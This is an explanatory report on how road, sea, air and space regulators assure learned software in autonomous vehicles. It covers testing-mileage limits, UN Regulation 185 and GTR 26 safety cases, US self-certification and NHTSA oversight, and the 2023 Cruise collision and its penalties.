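# How road, sea, air and space regulators assure learned autonomy, and what their differences mean for general-purpose AI

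## Why is learned software hard to certify?

Cars, ships, aircraft and spacecraft increasingly carry software that steers them or advises the person who does. Before these vehicles can operate around the public, somebody has to judge that they are safe enough. In some places a government authority makes that judgement before the product goes on sale, while in others the maker does and the authority steps in later if something goes wrong. Engineers call the evidence and argument behind the judgement assurance, and certification is the formal decision based on it.

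The usual methods of assurance were developed for programs that people write line by line. Much of the newer software is instead trained on examples. Developers collect, for instance, a few million photographs of roads with every pedestrian marked, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs agree with the markings. A part of a system made this way is called a learned component. Road, sea, air and space authorities differ over what would prove such a component safe, but they face the same problem. The usual proof depends on reading the software, but nobody can usefully read a trained network, and testing only partly makes up for that.

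### From hazard to line of code

Suppose first that programmers write a camera-based obstacle detector by hand. Safety engineers start with a hazard, in this case that the vehicle hits something in its path. They derive a requirement from it, for example that the detector must report any object taller than 30 centimetres within 80 metres, in under a fifth of a second. Designers divide the job among modules that clean up the image, find outlines and estimate distance. Programmers write the code for each module, and testers check the code against the requirement it serves.

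This chain depends on traceability. Civil aviation has a very strict form of it in DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This shows that they have not forgotten a requirement or added code that nobody asked for.

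Replacing the hand-written detector with a trained network leaves the hazard and the top-level requirement unchanged. The detailed requirement is harder to specify, because nobody can write out what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. That is why developers train a network, and it means that the training pictures supply part of the detailed requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from "shall" statements. If the pictures include hardly any wheelchair users at dusk, the requirement to detect them is missing in practice, and no document shows the gap.

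Developers see the same property as a strength. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its software learns what is relevant from data rather than relying on "brittle human priors". This probably does make for better driving, but it also means that no engineer wrote down what the network treats as relevant, so no reviewer can check it.

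Code review also fails for learned software. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and a reviewer can't tell from an individual weight how the network will respond to a pedestrian. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that DO-178C's traceability objectives are "not achievable for an ML model". It finds a way around this for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, because the standard drops its objectives for low-level requirements at that level. An obstacle detector that a vehicle relies on to avoid collisions would be very unlikely to qualify.

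Testers also lose one of their best tools, code coverage. In ordinary code, a branch that handles night driving doesn't run in a daylight test, so a coverage tool flags it as untested. In a neural network, every image passes through more or less the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore score 100 per cent coverage, which makes the score worthless.

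Learned software may also meet conditions outside its training data. Heavy rain, fog and dust obscure cameras, and a detector trained mostly on clear days will still produce an output for a foggy image. That output may be correct, but nobody can confirm this by inspecting the lines of code that handle fog, because there are none. Moving the network from the powerful computers used for training to the small one in the vehicle can also change its outputs slightly.

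A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer for the same image on the same hardware, although people often say it behaves randomly. The inference from the tested images to all the untested ones is statistical. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper overstates the problem by also treating the network's output itself as non-deterministic.

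Designers can restore part of the chain by surrounding the network with checks. Waymo runs a separate validation layer that compares every planned path with hard physical constraints and traffic law, and blocks any path that violates them. Engineers can write requirements for such a check. But Waymo describes the layer itself as AI-based, and a check on paths cannot account for an obstacle the vehicle has not detected.

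Standards bodies have known about the gap for years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing aerospace standards for compatibility with machine learning and concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. A proposal to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, which GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* page reproduces, raised a similar concern, warning that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop learned software.

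### Learning, autonomy and change after release

Much autonomy involves no learning. An autopilot that holds an altitude follows control laws that engineers wrote, as does a spacecraft that shuts down its instruments when the battery runs low. Learned software can also have little autonomy. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace has built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. A rule about autonomy may therefore not address learning, and a rule about learning may apply even to a tool that only gives advice.

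Whether the component keeps learning in use also matters a great deal. Developers can freeze a network before release, so that its weights stay fixed until someone installs a new version, or they can let it adjust its weights from experience in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, and its initial approvals will cover only learned AI. EASA will at first accept only networks that developers train offline on labelled examples. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN's new rules for road vehicles assume that no learning inside the vehicle changes its driving in real time.

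Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the weights change, the earlier results describe a different product. Freezing the weights solves this only until developers retrain the network and release a new version. Someone must then decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

Legal systems differ in who decides whether a product meets the rules. Under type approval, a government authority must approve a design before anyone may sell or use it, as Japan requires for new car models. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority investigates afterwards. Carmakers in Canada, for example, certify their own vehicles against national standards.

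Three more terms describe what the authority, or the maker, examines. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a function is designed to work, including place, weather, traffic, speed and the state of the system. EU law (EUR-Lex) defines automated valet parking as a parking function within an ODD. That ODD might be a single multi-storey garage at walking pace. For a learned component, developers also use the ODD to work out which pictures they need to collect.

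A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with a single performance score that has a fixed pass mark. A safety case for the obstacle detector might include the claim that the vehicle can always stop in time, supported by braking calculations, detection results for each lighting condition, and an account of what happens if the camera fails.

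A safety management system (SMS) is a set of documented and audited processes that an organisation uses to find and control risks over a product's life. A manufacturer's SMS would specify, for instance, who must be told when a vehicle fails to detect a cyclist, and who has the authority to withdraw the software.

### How much can testing prove?

If nobody can read the network, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. We can calculate how much assurance this can provide.

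Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that the miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)^n. A tester who wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below r needs n to be so large that a system as bad as r would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

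The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when r is small, ln(1 − r) is about −r. The same calculation works with hours or landings instead of miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that test cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

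That is a lower bound, because it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the same method gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take the cars 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years. Drivers cause injuries about 70 times as often as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a similar limit.

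The human benchmark has changed a little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports between 1.1 and 1.4 US road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required mileage would fall to about 224 million. Stricter targets raise it much more. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of half the human death rate, adds a safety factor of two, and calculates a requirement of 844 million miles.

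These numbers are all small compared with aviation's. For the most serious failures, the target for airliners is around one per billion flight hours. Dividing three by that rate gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would still need more than three centuries, so no test programme will ever establish such a rate directly.

The road figure, however, no longer looks out of reach. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Over that distance its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths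 alone, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo also drove those miles after it had put driverless cars on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock's warning was about proving safety beforehand. Waymo treats the record as validation after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether each release is ready.

The 3/r rule also assumes that trials are independent and representative, but real fleets violate both assumptions. Cars with identical model weights share the same flaws, and repeated trips down the same road in the same weather add very little evidence. Waymo notes that its operating cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record cannot support a claim about driving in snow.

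Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 driverless crashes in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles and three versions of the software. If the count restarts with every version, none of them gets halfway to 275 million miles. Restarting from zero is surely too strict, since successive versions have a lot in common. But the formula doesn't specify how much an old version's miles should count toward a new version's total, so someone has to decide.

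*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation. If a claim fails even under ideal conditions, it is certainly too optimistic, and people still make such claims. The post does object that the RAND approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds a driverless car without taking abundant precautions, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers had before it began. This seems right, and it means that at one failure per billion hours, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence.

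### What regulators can ask for instead

Regulators are left to ask for evidence about the development process, the product's performance, or its record in service. The UN's 2026 rules for driverless cars draw on all three through audited safety management, credible testing and continuous monitoring in use (UN News, 2026).

Process evidence covers how developers chose and labelled the data, how they trained the network, and who checked the work. It is available before release, and it partly replaces the lost link between requirement and code. But a careful team can still produce a bad network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern at the FAA, which thinks a joint aviation standard now in preparation emphasises development processes at the expense of evaluating the finished model.

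Performance evidence addresses that worry by measuring the finished model in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. But the 3/r limit applies wherever failures must be very rare. Manufacturers may also tune a system to the tests. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, raises this danger about fixed sets of driving scenarios in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), and wants authorities to keep updating and randomising them.

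Service records provide more real-world data than any test programme can, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Calculating a failure rate also requires the miles driven as well as the number of crashes, so ITF recommends that authorities require operators to report incidents together with the distances their vehicles covered and the environments they drove in.

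## How do the UN's vehicle rules approve a driverless car?

In Geneva on 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common technical rules for road vehicles, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. These systems are the hardware and software that do all of a car's driving while they are active. Under the rules, an authority audits the company, judges its safety case, may run its own tests, and then monitors how the cars perform on the road. The two texts share nearly all their technical requirements, which apply in the same way to trained networks and hand-written software.

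### Why there are two texts

The two new texts fall under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, falls under the 1958 Agreement. Countries in that treaty can recognise each other's type approvals, so once a German authority has approved a design, Japan can accept it without repeating the work. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members agree on technical requirements that each then puts into national law in its own way. This treaty involves no approvals, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

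GTR 26 has existed since the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists twelve parties in favour, among them China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the UK and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not change the law in any of these places. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, each party should now start adding all or part of the text to its own rules. A party that finds it cannot do so must tell the forum why in writing.

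Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

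Governments are also writing a guidance and interpretation document for both texts. It adds no new obligations but will explain what kind of evidence authorities should expect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027. The first applicants under Regulation 185 could therefore be working from a draft.

Mutual recognition makes each approval matter more, because a car approved in one country can be used on another's roads. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities in paragraph 17 of the regulation also apply to an authority that only accepts a foreign approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the UK's reply that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. That makes sense, since recognition is meant to avoid repeating the work,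 but it also means that a country without experts in automated driving will depend entirely on another country's experts.

### What the maker has to show

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' trade group, commented paragraph by paragraph on the January 2026 draft of GTR 26. In that draft, section 4 covers the driving requirements, section 5 the maker's other duties, and section 6 the authority's assessment. Regulation 185 has the corresponding material in sections 6, 7 and 8, so the safety case is at 5.3 in GTR 26 and at 7.3 in Regulation 185. Late edits in June added and removed a few smaller paragraphs.

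The authority first audits the company's safety management system (6.1). Paragraph 5.1 requires the company to have this system, which must include procedures for managing risk (5.1.3) and for passing safety requirements on to suppliers (5.1.4.2). An auditor might pick one near miss from the company's files and check who received the report, who decided what to do, and when the fix reached the cars. The Alliance objects that the draft leaves open how often audits must happen and doesn't clearly specify what qualifications the auditors need (6.1.4).

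Next is the safety case, which contains a description of the system, a safety concept that explains how the design deals with hazards, and an argument that the result is safe enough. Paragraph 5.3.3 requires makers to set out the argument as claims, arguments and evidence.

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi. It might claim that the taxi gives way to anyone about to use a zebra crossing, by day or night, anywhere in its operational design domain. It might argue that the taxi always approaches a crossing slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people. The evidence would include detection rates at that distance, braking measurements and records from road trials. An assessor can challenge any part of this. The night-time trials may have included very few people in dark clothes, or the engineers may have measured braking only on dry roads. Either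 gap would leave the claim unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is.

Someone independent must also review the case under 5.3.4. The January draft did not specify whether that person must come from outside the company, and the Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers.

The safety case must also cover failures. Amendments from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require the maker to describe how each driving feature responds to a failure, for instance by using backup systems or withdrawing the function. The UN calls the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance on paragraph 7.3.1.14 of Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes it as a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights flashing. The regulation specifies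 when a car must reach this state, but not how it gets there or where it should stop.

Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because no company can stage every dangerous situation on a real road. But a simulation that leaves out the glare of a low sun will make a camera-based detector look better than it is. Paragraph 5.2.1 therefore sets credibility rules for simulation. Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, added in June, requires makers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. The requirements also cover the qualifications of the staff who work with the tools. The authority checks all this under 6.2.

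Makers must combine simulation with track tests and real-world driving (5.2.3). The lawyer Ben Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient. The methods can also be used to check each other. For example, if a car brakes two metres later on the track than in a simulation of the same manoeuvre, the company learns about the car's braking and finds an inaccuracy in its simulator.

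Finally, the authority may test the car itself. GTR 26 leaves this confirmatory testing "at the option of the Contracting Party" (6.3.3), and it can take place on a track or in real traffic (6.3.3.4). Proposed guidance on the matching paragraph of Regulation 185 (8.3.3.1), as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets the assessor choose scenarios in light of the safety case and run them in simulation if the simulation tools are good enough. The scenarios may lie inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. A test outside it could show whether a car approved only for dry weather detects that it has started to snow.

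A few dozen such runs aren't enough to establish a low failure rate, but one bad run can show that a claim in the safety case is false.

### What happens once the cars are on the road

Every car must carry a data storage system for automated driving (GTR 26, paragraph 4.3.1 and Annex 6). Gardner expects the recordings to help accident investigators, regulators and insurers. The specification still has gaps. In an October 2026 list of problems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the UK points out that the recorder does not have to log remote termination, where someone disables the driving feature from a distance.

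Makers must also monitor their fleets and report what goes wrong. The January draft distinguishes "significant" from "critical" occurrences (2.13.1 and 2.13.2), and Annex 4 sets thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance complains that getting a bandage at a pharmacy might count as an injury, and that a car with one broken sensor may need towing after a trivial bump. Both complaints seem fair, although excess reports are surely a smaller problem than missed incidents.

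Some events may go unreported. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal in which SAE International observes that makers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a car that reaches one in an unsafe place. On this reading, a taxi that parks across a tram line has done what the rule requires, and its maker need not report it. If a tram then hits the taxi, the crash may well be reportable, but that report would come too late to help prevent it.

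A report does not automatically lead to a repair either. In May 2026 the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance for paragraph 7.1.8.2 of Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the guidance, makers would analyse every occurrence but could close one without taking every corrective action they had identified. This is reasonable, since a change that fixes a rare fault can introduce a more common one. By October the Commission was proposing amendments that would tie findings more explicitly to corrective action and to a review of the approval. It also wants makers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which are a serious possibility when thousands of cars run identical software.

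The Commission also wants to detect danger before anyone gets hurt. It tested simple warning measures on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of human drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. The results are promising, but they come from human drivers. A driverless car may keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still crash because it failed to recognise a fallen motorcyclist.

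### How good is a competent and careful driver?

All this evidence has to show that the system is safe enough. Under paragraph 3.1 of GTR 26, the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It must also not pose an unreasonable risk, and its driving "shall not cause collisions" (4.1.2.1).

The Alliance calls the collision rule unachievable, citing blocked sensors, the unpredictable behaviour of other people and the physics of stopping. The word "cause" in the rule partly addresses this objection, since a car rammed from behind at a red light has not caused the collision. But causation is often harder to settle, as the draft acknowledges in a footnote.

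The comparison with a human driver is more troublesome, because the regulation doesn't define that driver. On 31 May 2026, less than four weeks before the vote, the UK was still proposing guidance on how to apply the comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which concerns paragraph 3.2.3(b) of Regulation 185. The maker would explain how it had determined and applied the benchmark, taking national differences into account. It could use either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach.

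A reference driver could be a simple mathematical model. If a driver travelling at speed v takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, the car stops after a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 24 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35. If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, the quicker driver stops in time and the slower one hits the child. An automated system that also hits the child has therefore failed against the first reference driver but matched the second. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, so whoever chooses the reference time strongly influences whether the system passes.

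The maker could instead compare the car's crash rate with that of real drivers. Real drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating their average is easier than matching a competent and careful driver. To address this, later wording of the guidance requires any data on driver populations to be appropriately selected and processed, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

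A behaviour-based approach would presumably check whether the system does what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars where a child might step out. This can give a different verdict from a comparison with a reference driver model. A system with very fast reactions might pass the parked cars at full speed and still outperform the model in every simulated emergency, even though a careful driver would have slowed down and pedestrians would probably prefer that the car did too.

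Under the later wording, the benchmark is a "general concept", makers can combine approaches, and no approach is presumed to be better. Governments agreed on the phrase without agreeing on how to measure it. That flexibility has some merit, since a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry may need different comparisons. But with mutual recognition, a lenient choice that one authority accepts can carry over to every other country that applies the regulation.

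### Can an argument replace a pass mark?

The whole scheme has this flexibility. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, welcomed this as a way to keep safety high while leaving room for innovation. A better reason for it is that a fixed list of track tests covers only a tiny part of what a car will meet in a city, and also has the problems of tuning and rare failures already described. With a safety case, the company must at least explain why its results should hold in situations it never tested.

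The Alliance disagrees, arguing that regulating a company's process does not establish a "safety performance floor" because the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved. Makers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, so testing could continue indefinitely. The Alliance also thinks that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as GTR 26 envisages.

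The Alliance's members would bear the cost of compliance, and it complains both that the rules are too vague about how much testing is enough and that they are too prescriptive about simulation staff and paperwork. It also supported adopting GTR 26, and says the safety case should be the "meaningful proof of safety". Its point about capacity is harder to dismiss. A moderately competent official can check a result against a pass mark, but assessing a safety case requires finding the flaw in an argument that a large team of specialists has spent years preparing.

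In its October papers, the UK identifies requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 that section 8 gives authorities no specific way to assess, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It asks whether to align, simplify or remove section 8. Governments have time to fix this, since the drafting group's mandate runs for another three years and its final amendments are due by January 2029. But Regulation 185 could take effect two years before that deadline.

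### What the rules require of learned software

Paragraph 50 of GTR 26 describes the regulation as "technology neutral". But the draft included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper to clarify it in December 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). The rules also assume that the software does not learn while it drives, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith reported. Beyond that, a maker uses the safety case to prove a trained network safe, as it would for anything else.

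This helps developers greatly because nothing in the scheme depends on traceability, so losing it does not block approval as it can in aviation. However, a maker could satisfy the general requirements with fairly thin evidence about its training data, unless the assessor knows enough to press for more.

Japan has raised the hardest case, end-to-end driving, in which a single trained model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Such systems handle traffic flexibly and depend less on expensive detailed maps. But in a paper for the October 2026 meeting, Japan listed concerns that their decision-making is opaque, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident could be hard to find. It proposed identifying the issues, discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amending the rules if necessary.

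Governments and companies have since responded, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's account of their views. They broadly agree that Regulation 185 already works for end-to-end systems and that these should not be a special case. They also agree that explaining accidents is important, and Japan wants to explore that further. These positions are hard to reconcile, because in-service monitoring protects people only if the maker can find out why a car failed and correct it. If a car with separate modules hits a cyclist, engineers can check whether it failed to detect the cyclist or detected them and planned badly. With a single model, they may have no such intermediate result to inspect. They can retrain it on similar scenes and test it again, but they may never learn whether they removed the cause.

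A separate UN group is looking at artificial intelligence in vehicles generally. The UK and Germany proposed it in March 2025 because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop such software. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another motive was that general AI laws then emerging in some regions might not suit the car industry. The group was to review existing research and standards, write guidance on best practice, report back, and consider whether more was needed. The EU insisted that this should not rule out binding requirements later.

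An earlier draft resolution on AI in road vehicles became only a "guidance document" in 2024 because the text was not mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new group's one-year plan proved too ambitious, and the forum revised the group's terms of reference in March 2026. Sweden supported the revision but said that someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI. The UK and Germany had identified much the same gap a year earlier.

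The group's draft of 23 April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes closest so far to an answer. It defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems" (neural networks) trained with machine learning. It covers networks that perceive, plan, control the car's motion or drive end to end, and those with other uses, such as assessing the driver's state. The draft groups the risks by five stages of a system's life: specification, model architecture and training, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring in use.

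A pedestrian detector could go wrong at each stage. The specification might omit people on electric scooters. In training, the network might learn to associate pedestrians with pavements and miss someone walking along a motorway. The people who label the pictures might mark children inconsistently. During validation, near-duplicates of the training pictures might end up in the test set and inflate the score. After release, a new fashion in reflective clothing might cause errors that nobody notices for months.

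An auditor could turn a list like this into questions for a manufacturer, which is roughly what the authorities lacked. The draft is a reference document, however, and offers only initial approaches to managing the risks. It also notes that current rules may need to be evaluated to see whether they properly address testing and updating AI.

### How the EU, the UK and China differ

The EU introduced its own type approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022, ahead of the UN, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026 the Commission decided it could begin to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets the technical conditions.

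These look much more like a traditional test. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers place a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a downward ramp, and the car has to stop for it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A pass mark is practical because cars in a car park move slowly in a confined space, so a short list of scenarios covers much of what can happen.

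Even so, the maker helps set the test. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the maker specifies its size. The authority can demand additional scenarios, and would need to if the maker chose an object taller than a toddler.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and regulation in use. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval, and the Act to govern who may run the vehicles and how the government supervises them afterwards. The government still has to write much of the secondary legislation.

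China voted for GTR 26 and published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. China's representative told the UN's working party in January that the national rules start from the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the Chinese standard requires the system to be able to change lanes as it brings the car to safety, whereas the UN text leaves the method to the manufacturer.

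## How does the United States oversee driverless cars without approving them first?

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, so no federal official has to approve a driverless car before it carries passengers. None of those standards tests how well a car drives, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees the driving only once the car is on the road. Some states, notably California, also require permits.

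### What the maker certifies

Congress created NHTSA in 1966 and told it to set minimum standards for vehicles. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) explains that the standards set a level of performance and leave the design to the maker. A brake standard, for example, limits the distance a car may take to stop from a given speed. Other standards cover lights, mirrors, seat belts and protection in a crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the law requires objective, measurable terms so that makers can determine for themselves whether their cars comply.

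No federal standard tests whether a car notices a cyclist or gives way at a junction. None was needed when all drivers were human, because the states tested and licensed them. In a driverless car the software is the driver, and neither federal vehicle standards nor state driver licensing covers it. Sidley notes that there is still no federal regulation of automated driving.

A company can therefore add an automated driving system to an ordinary car without federal approval if it keeps the steering wheel and pedals. Removing these controls is harder because the standards assume a human driver. A maker can apply for an exemption, but the law normally limits each exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA has reviewed 81 standards to find where they obstruct designs without manual controls, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. This change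 would help Tesla, which plans a taxi without manual controls.

The agency also wants to start testing how vehicles drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and a test for each in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He said a maker should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. NHTSA had scheduled a first consultation for October 2026 and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

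In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

### How NHTSA learns of a problem

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under a standing order. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

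A crash in Santa Monica shows the order in use. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit the child, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened a defect investigation.

However, the order covers only crashes, and a car can drive dangerously without hitting anything. Media reports prompted NHTSA to investigate Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

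An investigation can end in a recall, which federal law requires when a vehicle has a safety-related defect, even if the vehicle meets every federal standard. There is no federal driving test for cars, so federal law covers how they drive only because NHTSA can treat bad driving as a defect, much like a faulty fuel pump.

### California's permits

California does require permission in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit or add restrictions to it.

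A state law in force since July 2026 lets police, who previously had nobody to ticket, issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began pulling over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

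Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the car's attempt to reach its fallback state caused some of the harm.

Cruise met officials the next day, but its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had planned to play the video without explaining what it showed, and that connection problems disrupted playback in some meetings. The DMV maintained that it had seen only footage ending at the first stop. It learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

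NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

The penalties took longer. In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 settlement with Cruise. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

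The DMV got the cars off California's roads in 22 days by suspending the company's permits. NHTSA had no permit to suspend, and nearly a year later it fined the company for its reporting rather than its driving. Depending on the company for the facts slowed both agencies. The federal focus on reporting was reasonable, because a regulator that relies on evidence from the road needs honest reports even more than one that tests cars itself.

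### What does it mean to recall a driving habit?

In a traditional recall, owners take their cars to a garage and a mechanic replaces a part. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update the software remotely, so its recalls involve no dealers, no letters to owners and usually no parts.

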